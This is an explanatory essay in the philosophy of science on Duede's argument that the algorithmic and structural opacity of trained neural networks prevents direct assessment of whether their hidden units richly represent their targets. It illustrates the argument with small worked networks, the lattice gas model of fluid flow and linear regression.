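# Why opacity blocks direct assessment of whether deep learning models richly represent their targets

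## What it means for a deep learning model to represent its target richly

A deep learning model is a neural network with several layers and many numerical settings, which a computer has adjusted to fit data. Scientists use such models to predict the structure of proteins, the properties of materials and the weather. A model's target is the thing scientists use it to study or predict. People who work with these models often speak as if a model's insides mirrored its target. For example, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that protein language models, which are networks trained on the letter sequences of proteins, acquire "representations of structure and function from sequences".

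Whether deep learning models richly represent their targets is a question for the philosophy of science, separate from whether they predict well. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Eamon Duede (2023) accepted that the models represent their targets, but argued that they do so only in a highly idealized way. Duede also argued that examining a network's parts cannot settle the question because the networks are opaque, meaning that we cannot tell how, or even whether, their parts relate to the target.

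### Inside a feed-forward network

The simplest deep learning model is the feed-forward network, in which numbers pass in one direction from input to output. A small one might forecast tomorrow's noon temperature at a weather station from today's temperature, air pressure and humidity. Real forecasting models take in far more data and connect their layers in more complex ways. In the small network, three input units hold the three readings. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit with weights 0.5, −2 and 1 and a bias of 1, receiving rescaled readings of 3, 1 and 0.5, computes 1.5 − 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 1 and passes on 1. If the sum had been −1, it would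 have passed on 0.

A whole layer does this for all its units at once:

$$h^{(l)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(l-1)}$ is the list of numbers arriving from the layer before (for the first layer, the input $x$ itself), $W^{(l)}$ is the table of weights, $b^{(l)}$ the list of biases, and $\sigma$ the non-linear function. If $f_l$ stands for the step that layer $l$ performs, the network of $L$ layers is a set of functions nested inside one another:

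$$f(x) = f_L(f_{L-1}(\cdots f_2(f_1(x))\cdots))$$

The last layer usually leaves out $\sigma$ when the output is a quantity such as a temperature. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Below, "component" means a hidden unit, a weight, or a group of these.

The weights start out random. Training changes them so as to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the recorded answers. For the weather network it could be the average squared error over $n$ past days,

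$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\right)^2$$

where $\theta$ is the full set of weights and biases, $x_i$ the readings on day $i$, and $y_i$ the temperature that the station recorded the day after. The computer works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, moves all of them a little that way, and repeats: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, with $\eta$ a small step size. It is worth noticing what the loss leaves out. It contains readings, recorded temperatures and outputs, and no term in it concerns what a hidden unit ought to mean. The hidden layers are free to settle into any arrangement that gets the temperatures right.

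After training, each hidden layer applies a learned transformation to its input. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, gives the usual geometric picture, in which each data sample is a point in a high-dimensional space and each layer moves the points into an arrangement that is easier for the next layer to process. In a network that sorts its inputs into classes, a flat boundary may separate one class from another at the last hidden layer. These spaces have far too many dimensions for anyone to picture, and even networks considered very small today have tens of millions of adjustable weights.

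Engineers call the result of a learned transformation a "representation". That word is where the trouble starts.

### Two senses of "representation"

Duede objects that the engineers' use of "representation" conflates two ideas. A functional representation is an internal state that counts as a representation because of its role in producing behaviour. A relational representation stands for a target by denoting, resembling or corresponding to it.

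In the functional sense, asking whether a deep learning model contains representations is close to trivial. The input of a feed-forward network can affect the output only by way of the hidden layers, so if the network predicts anything, its hidden states do work in producing the prediction. (A single unit can be idle, if every weight leading out of it is zero. A whole layer can't be.)

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "represent", and arranged the uses in three levels. At the least demanding level, a state represents whatever it carries information about. By this standard, any non-constant function of some data represents the data, and your heart rate represents how excited you are. The next level requires that the information bear on the system's goals, or that it come in a format that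 later stages could use. The signals leaving the retina, for instance, contain the identity of the object in view, but a simple linear read-out could not extract it. At the most demanding level, the system must use the state, so that it affects what happens downstream.

Hidden layers automatically meet the information standard because they are functions of the input, but meeting it does very little to determine what they represent. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. By the information standard, such a cell represents an edge in the image, but also a boundary between two objects in the world or a small element of some texture. The standard also cannot account for error. When a person wearing glasses that flip the view reaches left for a cup on the right, their visual system seems to have misrepresented where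 the cup is, yet its states carry just as much information as anyone else's.

Scientists rely on the relational sense when they learn about the world from models. In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg begin with a shipbuilder who must find out how powerful an engine an ocean liner needs. The shipbuilder pulls a scale model through a tank, measures the resistance it meets, and uses fluid mechanics to turn the result into a claim about the full-sized ship. This reasoning depends on the scale model standing for the ship. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning, from a model to conclusions about its target, surrogative inference.

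Being useful inside a network does not guarantee a relation of that kind. Suppose one hidden unit in the weather network becomes active on certain days and raises the forecast when it does. The unit has a function, and it may also stand for an approaching warm front. Or it may be just an intermediate sum that helps produce the right answer and stands for nothing a meteorologist could name.

Whether deep learning models capture the true regularities of their targets is an open question. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), networks could probably approximate the functions that describe a system, at least over the available data, without approximating the underlying regularities. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defends the opposite expectation, that activations in networks that generalise well correspond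 to entities in the world.

### What the input and output layers already settle

On the relational question, Duede thinks a deep learning model does represent something, because its input and output layers denote measured states of the target, in the way that a name denotes its bearer. The input layer of the weather network holds a temperature, a pressure and a humidity, each taken from an instrument at a particular place and time. The output layer holds a value that scientists compare with a later reading from the same station. The trained network as a whole therefore relates some states of the atmosphere to others, so it has a target regardless of what happens in the layers between.

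Denotation is easy to establish, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) discusses a deliberately extreme case from Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen, who hold that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if somebody stipulates that it does. Even if they are right, the salt shaker provides no information about Madagascar's geography. The network's inputs and outputs are connected to the target by more than stipulation, since instruments supply the input values and the loss ties the output to what the instruments later record. But these connections fix the meaning of only the inputs and outputs.

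Having a target also doesn't make a model good. Nguyen and Frigg imagine a shipbuilder who has no plans or measurements and uses an empty barrel as a model of the ship. The barrel represents the ship, but badly. A theory of representation has to allow for such cases, because otherwise no inaccurate model would count as a model of anything.

Kieval does not find Duede's minimal link sufficient. He argues that on any account that explains representation by a definite relation between model and target, a network with a general-purpose design fails to qualify, because the people who build and use it never set up a mapping between its inner parts and features of the target. Duede and Kieval both locate the difficulty in the hidden layers, but they disagree about whether a model represents its target if its inputs and outputs have meaning and its hidden layers are uninterpreted. If we accept Duede's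 view that it does, the remaining question is how much of the hidden layers also has meaning.

### From highly idealized to richly representational

How richly a deep learning model represents its target is a matter of degree. Richly representational, or fine-grained, models are at one end of the scale, and most of their components can each be given a meaning in terms of the target. Highly idealized models are at the other end. They have a target but omit or distort most of its features, and many of their components have no meaning in terms of it.

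How richly a model represents its target is separate from how good the model is. Every part of J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, with electrons sitting in a cloud of positive charge, had a meaning, but the model was wrong. A model can also predict very well while most of its parts mean nothing. Duede marks the ends of the scale with two reference cases, both of which are respectable science.

The case at the rich end is linear regression. Give the weather station's data to a statistician and the result might be

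$$T_{\text{tomorrow}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 p + \beta_3 u$$

with $T$, $p$ and $u$ for today's temperature, pressure and humidity. The variables denote measured quantities. The coefficient $\beta_2$ has a meaning as well: it is the number of degrees by which the forecast changes for each extra unit of pressure, with temperature and humidity held fixed. Kieval spells out why this works. Every term is either a constant or a feature multiplied by one adjustable number, and the terms simply add, without interacting. A change in one feature therefore moves the prediction in a predictable direction, whatever values the others have. The modeller can also check how uncertainty in each coefficient feeds through to the result. None of this depends on the model being small. A regression with thousands of terms is too big for anyone to hold in mind, but each term can still be read.

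"Nearly every term" is the right description because the constant $\beta_0$ is the forecast for a day with a temperature of zero, no humidity and no air pressure, conditions that have never occurred at any weather station. A coefficient can also have a clear meaning without identifying a cause.

Networks resemble regression in one respect. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* explains, a network with ReLU units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region its output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. One could therefore write the network's forecast for any given day in the form of the equation above, with a slope in degrees per unit of pressure. But these slopes come from multiplying together the weights of all the layers, so they belong to the network as a whole, and they change when the next day's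 readings fall in another region. They describe how the output depends on the input but do not explain the individual hidden units.

The idealized end of the scale belongs to the lattice gas, a model of how fluids flow. The physicist Leo Kadanoff gave a plain account of it in a 1986 column. Imagine a flat grid of triangles with particles sitting at the corners, as Kadanoff, in *On two levels*, describes it. Every particle has a momentum of the same size, pointing in one of six directions along the grid lines. Time advances by two alternating steps:

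1. Each particle hops to the neighbouring site in the direction of its momentum.
2. At any site where the momenta of the particles add up to zero, all of them turn counterclockwise by 60 degrees. Everywhere else they carry on as they were.

For example, two particles that meet head-on leave in opposite directions along a different grid line. The collision conserves the number of particles and their total momentum, which is zero.

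That is the entire model. To get a fluid out of it, one averages the velocities of many particles over a region, which gives a flow velocity $\mathbf{u}$ at each place and time. Under the right conditions the averaged flow should obey the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe real fluids:

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} = -(\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} - \frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p + \nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0$$

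where $p$ is now the pressure in the fluid, $\rho$ its density and $\nu$ its viscosity. Kadanoff's explanation is that the first equation essentially expresses the conservation of momentum and the second the conservation of mass, and the collision rule has both conservation laws built in. The six-fold symmetry of the grid takes care of the rest. Kadanoff set a simulation of flow past a cylinder beside a wind-tunnel photograph of smoke behind a real one, and the two had similar patterns of swirls. The comparison was only qualitative at that date (the simulated flow and the real one did not even have the same Reynolds number, a measure of how strongly inertia outweighs viscosity), with quantitative work under way.

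In the lattice gas, more or less only the conserved quantities, the symmetry and the averages stand for something in the fluid. Real molecules are not confined to a grid. They move at all sorts of speeds and in any direction, and they don't turn 60 degrees counterclockwise when they collide. The model can still work because, as Rothman and Zaleski (2009) point out in *A simple model of fluid mechanics*, nearly all fluids, from the simplest gas to milk, flow according to the same equations despite their very different microscopic makeup. If the microscopic detail makes no difference to the flow, a model can get that detail wrong. Batterman and Rice, in *Minimal Model Explanations*, draw a stronger conclusion. In their view, such a model has the power to explain because of a story about why the details are irrelevant, not because of the features it happens to share with real systems.

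The lattice gas reproduces the swirls behind a cylinder, though its components mostly stand for nothing in the water. So a network's accurate weather forecasts don't by themselves show that its components stand for things in the atmosphere. This doesn't mean that networks are the same as the lattice gas. Physicists can explain which details don't matter in the lattice gas and why, but nobody yet has an equivalent explanation for a trained network. Duede nevertheless places deep learning models at the same end of the scale as the lattice gas, and Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, also treats them as highly idealized toy models.

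### What counts as a component having a meaning

The scale relies on a notion of what it is for a component to mean something, and philosophers disagree about what makes one thing a scientific representation of another. Four families of answers are relevant.

Similarity accounts hold that a model represents its target by being similar to it in relevant respects and to a relevant degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives Ronald Giere's example of scientists modeling water in a pipe as a continuous fluid. Water consists of separate molecules, but the model resembles it in how it behaves.

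Structural accounts require a mapping that pairs parts of the model with parts of the target and preserves the relations between them. The strictest version, isomorphism, requires each part of the model to match exactly one part of the target, and vice versa, while weaker versions allow some parts to be unmatched.

In a third family of accounts, the user takes the model to denote the target and interprets the model's parts. The Phillips–Newlyn machine, a set of tanks and pipes, models an economy because its users let a litre of water stand for a certain sum of money.

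Inferential accounts tie representation to the conclusions a model lets its users draw about the target, rather than to an underlying relation.

The scale of richness relies on similarity and structural mapping, because it involves checking each part of a model for a counterpart in the target. Similarity comes in degrees, and a mapping can cover many parts or few, so either can give "more richly" a meaning. Inferential and interpretation-based accounts make richness depend much more on what users do. On an inferential account, a hidden unit that resembles nothing in the atmosphere could still belong to a good representation, provided that scientists can draw justified conclusions from the network as a whole. On an interpretation-based account, a hidden unit has no meaning until someone gives it one, and the question is then whether that interpretation was reasonable.

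However, resemblance and correspondence are not enough to make a model represent its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him and intended nothing. Duede therefore has good reason to establish the target separately, by what the input and output layers denote, and to use resemblance and correspondence only to judge how much of the model's interior matches it.

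Under strict isomorphism, a model that gets its target's structure wrong does not represent the target at all, so a component that distorts a real feature would look the same as one that corresponds to nothing in the target. An account of representation that includes interpretation can distinguish the two, because a user may have a key that converts the distorted feature into a correct claim, as a map's legend converts colours into train lines. How idealized a network appears therefore depends somewhat on which account one uses.

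Weaker structural accounts allow a model to have features that are not yet known to represent anything or nothing, and this category suits hidden units well. In the old billiard-ball model of a gas, the balls' mass and velocity represent those of the atoms, their colours represent nothing, and physicists do not yet know whether the remaining features represent anything. After training, all of a network's hidden units start out in this last category. Moving a unit out of it requires knowing both what the unit does in the computation and whether anything in the target corresponds to it.

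## Structural opacity and algorithmic opacity

Anyone who has the file of a trained network can read every weight in it, but in practice a meteorologist who does so learns almost nothing about what a hidden unit does. Philosophers call this condition opacity, and Duede's claim that nobody can directly assess what networks represent relies on two kinds of it. Algorithmic opacity is ignorance of the rule by which a network turns inputs into outputs. Structural opacity is ignorance of how the network's parts carry out that rule. Both ideas come from the study of computer simulations, where even the people who wrote the programs could not follow everything that happened inside them.

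### Humphreys's definition of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a certain time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. Humphreys thought that simulations are generally opaque in this stronger sense. Most of them perform so many calculations, so quickly, that no person or group can reproduce or understand them in practice.

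The definition makes opacity relative to a particular knower at a particular time. One mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another considers trivial. Scientists run many simulations only because nobody can solve the underlying equations by hand, and Humphreys granted that if somebody found an exact solution, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes the impossibility in Humphreys's notion of opacity to be practical, since what people can know depends on their limited time, money and computing power. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. The strength of the impossibility matters for networks because Duede uses the stronger notion, on which nobody could know all the factors relevant to a model's behaviour. If the impossibility is only practical, a better tool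 could end it.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, pointed out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as an element, or what a person has to know about one. If an element is a large chunk of the computation, such as the state of a simulated climate at one date, then there are few elements, scientists look at them closely, and the simulation is not opaque. If an element is a single addition, there are far too many for anyone to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart considered a repair by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, which amounts to calling a computation opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand, and found it too narrow. It also seems too narrow for trained networks, because their arithmetic is rarely in doubt. A person who had checked every multiplication behind a forecast of 14 degrees would still not know why the network had arrived at 14.

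### Creel's three forms of transparency

The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that people can understand a computer system at one level and fail to understand it at another. Her examples include the Large Hadron Collider, where algorithms keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors register each second. Physicists there were considering using deep learning to choose which collisions to keep, although nobody would be able to reconstruct why the network had kept one and discarded another.

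Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level logical rules by which the system turns an input into an output. Its absence is what Duede calls algorithmic opacity.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code realizes the algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data.

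Functional and structural transparency differ because programmers can write the same algorithm in different languages and with different arrangements of parts. Creel focuses on systems that puzzle even the experts who build them, and leaves aside opacity that comes from company secrets or users' lack of training.

Genetic programming can leave people without functional transparency. A computer assembles programs from short pieces of code, compares their performance on a task and keeps the best. It then swaps pieces between those programs, mutates them at random and repeats the process. The final program may be long and unintuitive, and its programmers may know what class of algorithm it belongs to without knowing the algorithm itself.

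Human authors can produce the same result. Climate modellers combine separate models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and use kludges, which are local fixes with no theoretical motivation, to make them work together. The combined model may appear to follow a tidy algorithm even though the kludges have altered that algorithm.

Creel illustrates structural opacity with an example from cosmology. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, written in different languages. The comparison exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. They knew which calculation they wanted the packages to perform, but not how the code performed it.

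Creel asks for something like a map of the program's parts and their relations, from which a person could work out how the program treats inputs in general. Reading such code line by line does not provide this. For a long program it could take more than a human lifetime, and it would still not reveal how the steps work together or how much each one contributes. Following the program from one input to one output is not enough either, because the easiest path to follow may be the one that stops immediately with an error message.

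Run transparency covers what we cannot learn from the algorithm or the code. When scientists send telescopes up on balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, even if the software has no errors. Creel's other example is the risk scores that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Some rely on the number of previous arrests. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same crimes, those scores reproduce that bias, and a defendant could not discover it by studying the program.

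### From written programs to trained networks

For most of the programs Creel discusses, a person had an algorithm in mind and wrote code to implement it. Nobody writes the rule that a trained network follows, so Duede treats the weights as the code and the rule that emerges from training as the algorithm. A network is algorithmically opaque because nobody can identify the high-level rules that govern its learned transformations. It is structurally opaque because it is unclear whether or how the weights implement such rules. Duede's argument does not use run transparency.

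Creel had already noted that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. Engineers know how the learning algorithm works, but they cannot infer from this how the learned algorithm sorts its inputs.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, draw the same distinction. They regard the training procedure for a network as transparent in both senses. Its steps are well known, and students in a first machine learning course often implement backpropagation, the method for calculating how each weight affects the loss.

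The finished network is also transparent in one respect, since anyone can look up its weights, write out the function it computes and calculate the value of every hidden unit for any input. Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that networks are "fully transparent" mathematically, but adds that people mostly cannot interpret the mathematics in terms of the target. Beisbart's *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that opacity of Humphreys's kind explains only some of the trouble researchers report with machine learning, and that part of the rest is due to a lack of informative higher-level descriptions of the models.

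Humphreys's definition and Creel's levels can classify the same proof differently. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their computer ran for more than a month to check 1,834 graphs, and no one can check all that work by hand. If each of those steps counts as relevant, the process is opaque by Humphreys's definition. Yet Duede and Davey count it as transparent on both of Creel's upper levels, because Appel and Haken knew the procedure and how their program carried it out. At any moment, Appel and Haken could in principle have said which graph the computer was checking, and that it was doing so just as they would have.

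Duede and Davey then imagine a network that has learned to recognise four-colourable graphs and has never made a mistake. Observers might be able to say which graph it was processing, but they could not say how it was evaluating the graph.

Training is only partly transparent, because engineers know the procedure but generally can't explain why it produced these weights and not others. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this learning opacity, distinguishes it from the opacity of the finished prediction function, and looks for its sources in the complexity of the learning process.

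### Two networks that compare two rooms

A network small enough to see through makes it clear which question each kind of opacity leaves unanswered. Suppose that a network receives the temperatures of two rooms in degrees Celsius, $x_1$ for the living room and $x_2$ for the bedroom. It returns their absolute difference, which is the number of degrees between them regardless of which room is warmer. Network A does this with two hidden units:

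$$A(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Network B uses three, and gives the same answers as long as neither temperature is below zero:

$$B(x_1,x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

With the living room at 22 degrees and the bedroom at 19, the calculations run as follows.

| Network | Hidden unit | Value | What the unit could mean | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
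|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ | 3 | how much warmer the living room is | 1 | 3 |
| A | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ | 0 | how much warmer the bedroom is | 1 | 0 |
| B | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ | 3 | how much warmer the living room is | 2 | 6 |
| B | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ | 22 | temperature of the living room | −1 | −22 |
| B | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ | 19 | temperature of the bedroom | 1 | 19 |

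Both networks return 3. Network B works because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so its last two terms amount to $x_2 - x_1$. If the bedroom is warmer, this difference is the right answer and the first term is zero. If the living room is warmer, the difference has the wrong sign, and the first term corrects it by adding twice the temperature gap.

With these labels, both networks are easy to read, although the weight of 2 in network B is awkward. It cancels a negative number, and nothing in either room is twice as large as the gap. The unit that A and B share also has a different function in each. Without it, for 22 and 19 degrees, network A returns 0 and network B returns −3.

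Without its labels, network A is just a two-by-two table of incoming weights and a pair of outgoing ones. A patient reader could still recover the rule by considering two cases, one with $x_1$ larger and one with $x_2$ larger. But training would not normally produce such tidy numbers. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 8 and its outgoing weight by 0.125 leaves the output unchanged, so other weights would work as well as the 1s in network A. Each extra unit can also be on or off, which can double the number of combinations to consider. Given enough inputs, twenty units allow more than a million combinations, and a large network has millions of units.

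Suppose a network with millions of unlabelled units compares the two rooms. Engineers can run it as often as they like and look up any weight, but algorithmic opacity means that they don't know what rule it follows. If it returns 3 when the living room is at 22 degrees and the bedroom is at 19, it could be returning the absolute difference or subtracting the bedroom from the living room. A trial with a warmer bedroom would tell those two rules apart, but other rules would still fit. For example, networks A and B agree whenever both temperatures are zero or above, but in an unheated cabin with rooms at −2 and −5 degrees, A returns 3 and B returns 6. An engineer who had tried them only in heated houses would conclude that they were the same.

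Structural opacity concerns how the weights carry out the rule. Suppose the engineers learn that their huge network returns the absolute difference for all temperatures from zero upwards. They still don't know whether it works like A, like B or in some other way. They don't know which units matter or what any of them contributes.

The word "rule" is somewhat vague. One could say that A and B follow the same rule, or that they follow two rules with the same answers, since A adds two one-sided gaps while B corrects a signed difference. The more of the procedure one counts as part of the rule, the less falls under structural opacity. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, consider Creel's levels insufficiently detailed and use five instead: the functions a system computes, the procedures for computing them, the algorithms that spell out those procedures,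 the programs, and their physical execution. A and B share a function over the range of ordinary indoor temperatures but differ at lower levels. Facchini and Termine add that the level people need depends on their purpose. A biologist who wants to predict cancer may need only the function, whereas a computer scientist checking the model's reliability may want everything down to the hardware.

### Whether one opacity can occur without the other

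Creel maintains that a person can have any one of her forms of transparency without the others. For example, people can know the rule without knowing its realization. Suppose that a computer checks every combination of active units in the huge network and proves that the network returns the absolute difference for all temperatures between 0 and 40 degrees. Engineers who trust the proof know the rule, but they may still have no idea what any particular unit is for.

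The opposite case, in which the parts are readable but the rule is unknown, is more contentious. Imagine that each of the network's millions of units carries a correct label, such as "degrees by which the living room exceeds 20.5". A person could look up any unit, or follow a pair of temperatures from input to output, and still not notice that the network as a whole returns the gap between the rooms. Humphreys quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point about a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and it is hard to see how anyone would find turbulence or temperature in it.

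Creel makes the same point about neural networks. Someone who has a network's weights and an image could trace how thousands of units respond and predict how the network will classify the image. In a sense this person knows how the code realizes the algorithm, at least if the network is small. But they don't know why the classification succeeds, so they lack functional transparency.

Duede and Davey adopt Creel's levels but draw the opposite conclusion. They write that trained networks are opaque at the algorithmic level "and, thus, at the structural level, as well". If algorithmic opacity always implies structural opacity, then anyone who knows the structure must also know the algorithm. Creel had already rejected this inference, writing that Humphreys "does not get two transparencies for the price of one" in response to his assumption that breaking a computation into steps would also reveal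 its explicit algorithm.

The disagreement comes from two readings of "structural transparency". On the weaker reading, it means knowing what each part does and how the parts connect. The labelled network is transparent in this sense, though its rule can remain unknown. On the stronger reading, it means knowing how the parts carry out the rule, which requires knowing the rule. Duede and Davey use the stronger reading, since they require an understanding of how the code produces results in accordance with its algorithm. Creel's definition, knowledge of how an algorithm is realized in code, also fits the stronger reading. Her argument against Humphreys, however, is about step-by-step decomposition, which she herself calls only a partial form of structural transparency. So for structural transparency as Creel defines it, the inference in Duede and Davey looks correct, and independence holds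 in one direction only, because people can know a rule without knowing its realization but not the reverse.

The weaker reading is more relevant to rich representation, though. The labelled network counts as richly representational because every unit has a meaning in terms of the rooms, whether or not anyone can state the overall rule. So not knowing the rule does not by itself prevent people from finding out what individual units mean.

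### Boge's distinction and Humphreys's later term

Other philosophers have divided opacity along different lines. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists several distinctions that it considers related but not equivalent. One is by Florian Boge, who separates opacity about *how* a network learns from opacity about *what* it learns. (Anders Søgaard separates why a network gives a certain output from why its parameters took the values they did.)

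The word "how" makes Boge's how-opacity easy to confuse with structural opacity, which concerns how a finished network carries out its rule. How-opacity concerns the learning process, so it is closer to the learning opacity described above.

Boge's what-opacity is closer to algorithmic opacity, but it concerns the data. Suppose that all the training data come from houses with a heater in the living room, so that the living room is always warmer. Training could then produce a network with the single hidden unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which gets every recorded case right. Both its rule and the way its weights carry it out are obvious, so neither of Duede's kinds of opacity remains. But some what-opacity would remain, because an engineer who didn't know about the heaters would not know which regularity in the data had made such a simple rule sufficient.

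Humphreys later moved from the opacity of processes to the opacity of representations. The term "representational opacity" appears in Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, and Humphreys went on to apply it to deep networks. A third network for the two rooms illustrates the idea:

$$C(x_1,x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

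For a living room at 22 degrees and a bedroom at 19, the network computes 6 − 85 + 82 = 3, and it returns the correct gap for all other temperatures from zero upwards. You can learn both the rule and how the weights carry it out by working through the algebra. But the middle unit holds three times the living room temperature plus the bedroom temperature, a quantity heating engineers have no name for.

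Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains that Humphreys regarded the representations in deep networks as implicit, meaning that people must perform some inference or transformation to find out what they refer to. In network C the transformation is short. Subtracting the 41 in the last unit from the 85 in the middle one and halving the result gives 22, the temperature of the living room. But Humphreys thought that the methods for making such inferences in deep networks are often unknown. Alvarado and Humphreys also raised the possibility that some representations have features for which people have no familiar concepts, and that some of these representations may be permanently unknowable.

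## The argument that opacity blocks direct assessment

Duede's argument from structural and algorithmic opacity takes up only a short paragraph in the original and leaves some steps unstated. With those steps added, it runs as follows:

1. A network richly represents its target only if most of its components each have a meaning in terms of the target.
2. To read off how a hidden component relates to the target, a person needs structural transparency. They must know how that component helps to carry out the network's rule.
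3. To tell whether the hidden components relate to the target at all, a person needs algorithmic transparency. They must know the rule.
4. Nobody has structural or algorithmic transparency for a trained deep learning model.
5. So nobody can read off how its hidden components relate to the target (the local block), or tell by examining them whether they relate to it at all (the global block).
6. So nobody can settle by direct examination whether the network richly represents its target.

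In the small network that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from today's temperature, pressure and humidity, one hidden unit might hold 7.2 today. The local block prevents a meteorologist from working out whether 7.2 is the dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense), a measure of how settled the weather is, or something else. Because of the global block, they can't even tell whether any number in the hidden layers corresponds to anything in the atmosphere.

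Richness also covers how a model's parts fit together. Duede defines a model as more fine-grained the more systematically one can specify what its parts mean and how their arrangement contributes to that meaning. In a linear regression, even the plus signs have a meaning, because adding the terms means assuming that the effect of pressure doesn't depend on humidity. A list of isolated labels for hidden units wouldn't specify what their arrangement contributes, which is one reason to ask for knowledge of how the parts carry out a rule.

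"Direct examination" of a model must include using ordinary knowledge of the target and of where the data came from. Otherwise, no model of any kind would pass. For example, nobody could learn from a regression equation alone that $p$ stands for air pressure. An examiner knows this because the numbers came from a barometer.

Duede makes the argument about feed-forward networks but holds that it applies equally to recurrent networks, which take their own earlier states as input, and to transformers, the design behind most language models.

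### Why a missing rule leaves no mapping to check

On this argument, someone who wants to know what a single unit stands for needs the rule of the whole network, because the rule gives them a candidate mapping, which is a proposed pairing of parts of the network with features of its target. Suppose that a meteorologist had written the forecasting program by hand, using the rule "start from today's temperature, and take off two degrees if the dew point is close to it, because cloud is likely". Anyone who knows this rule knows that the program must work out the dew point somewhere. They can look for the variable that holds it and compare its values with the dew points measured at the station, which could show that the proposed pairing is wrong.

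A trained network comes with no such rule. Its hidden units do have formulas. A unit in the second hidden layer might compute

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5T - 2p + u + 1) - 1.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.2T + 0.7p - 0.4u) + 0.6\big)$$

and anyone can calculate $h$ for any day. But the formula doesn't name a feature of the atmosphere to compare $h$ with, and there are a great many to choose from. Even if somebody supplied a list of ten weather quantities and promised that ten hidden units matched them one to one, there would be 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair them up. With twenty of each there would be more than two quintillion. In practice nobody supplies the list either.

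A structural mapping has to preserve relations, so if two units combine in the next layer, their counterparts in the atmosphere should be related in some corresponding way. A person who knows the rule knows which relations matter, for example that the program compares the dew point with the temperature. Without the rule, they don't know which relations the mapping should preserve.

The lattice gas, a model of fluid flow in which particles hop around a triangular grid, differs from deep learning models in that physicists wrote its rule themselves. They can go through the rule step by step and see that the conserved momentum has a counterpart in a real fluid but the 60-degree turn does not. Because they know the rule, they can establish directly that the lattice gas is highly idealized, just as statisticians who know a regression's rule can establish directly that it is fine-grained.

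### Neither verdict is available

If the argument works, it rules out any direct demonstration that deep learning models represent their targets richly, or that they don't. Duede is explicit that it doesn't show the models fail to do so, and it leaves open finding the answer indirectly. Geologists, for example, know a good deal about the Earth's core from the way earthquake waves travel through the planet, though nobody has drilled that far. Duede therefore turns to indirect evidence, and bases the further claim that the models are highly idealized on the failure of that evidence, not on opacity alone.

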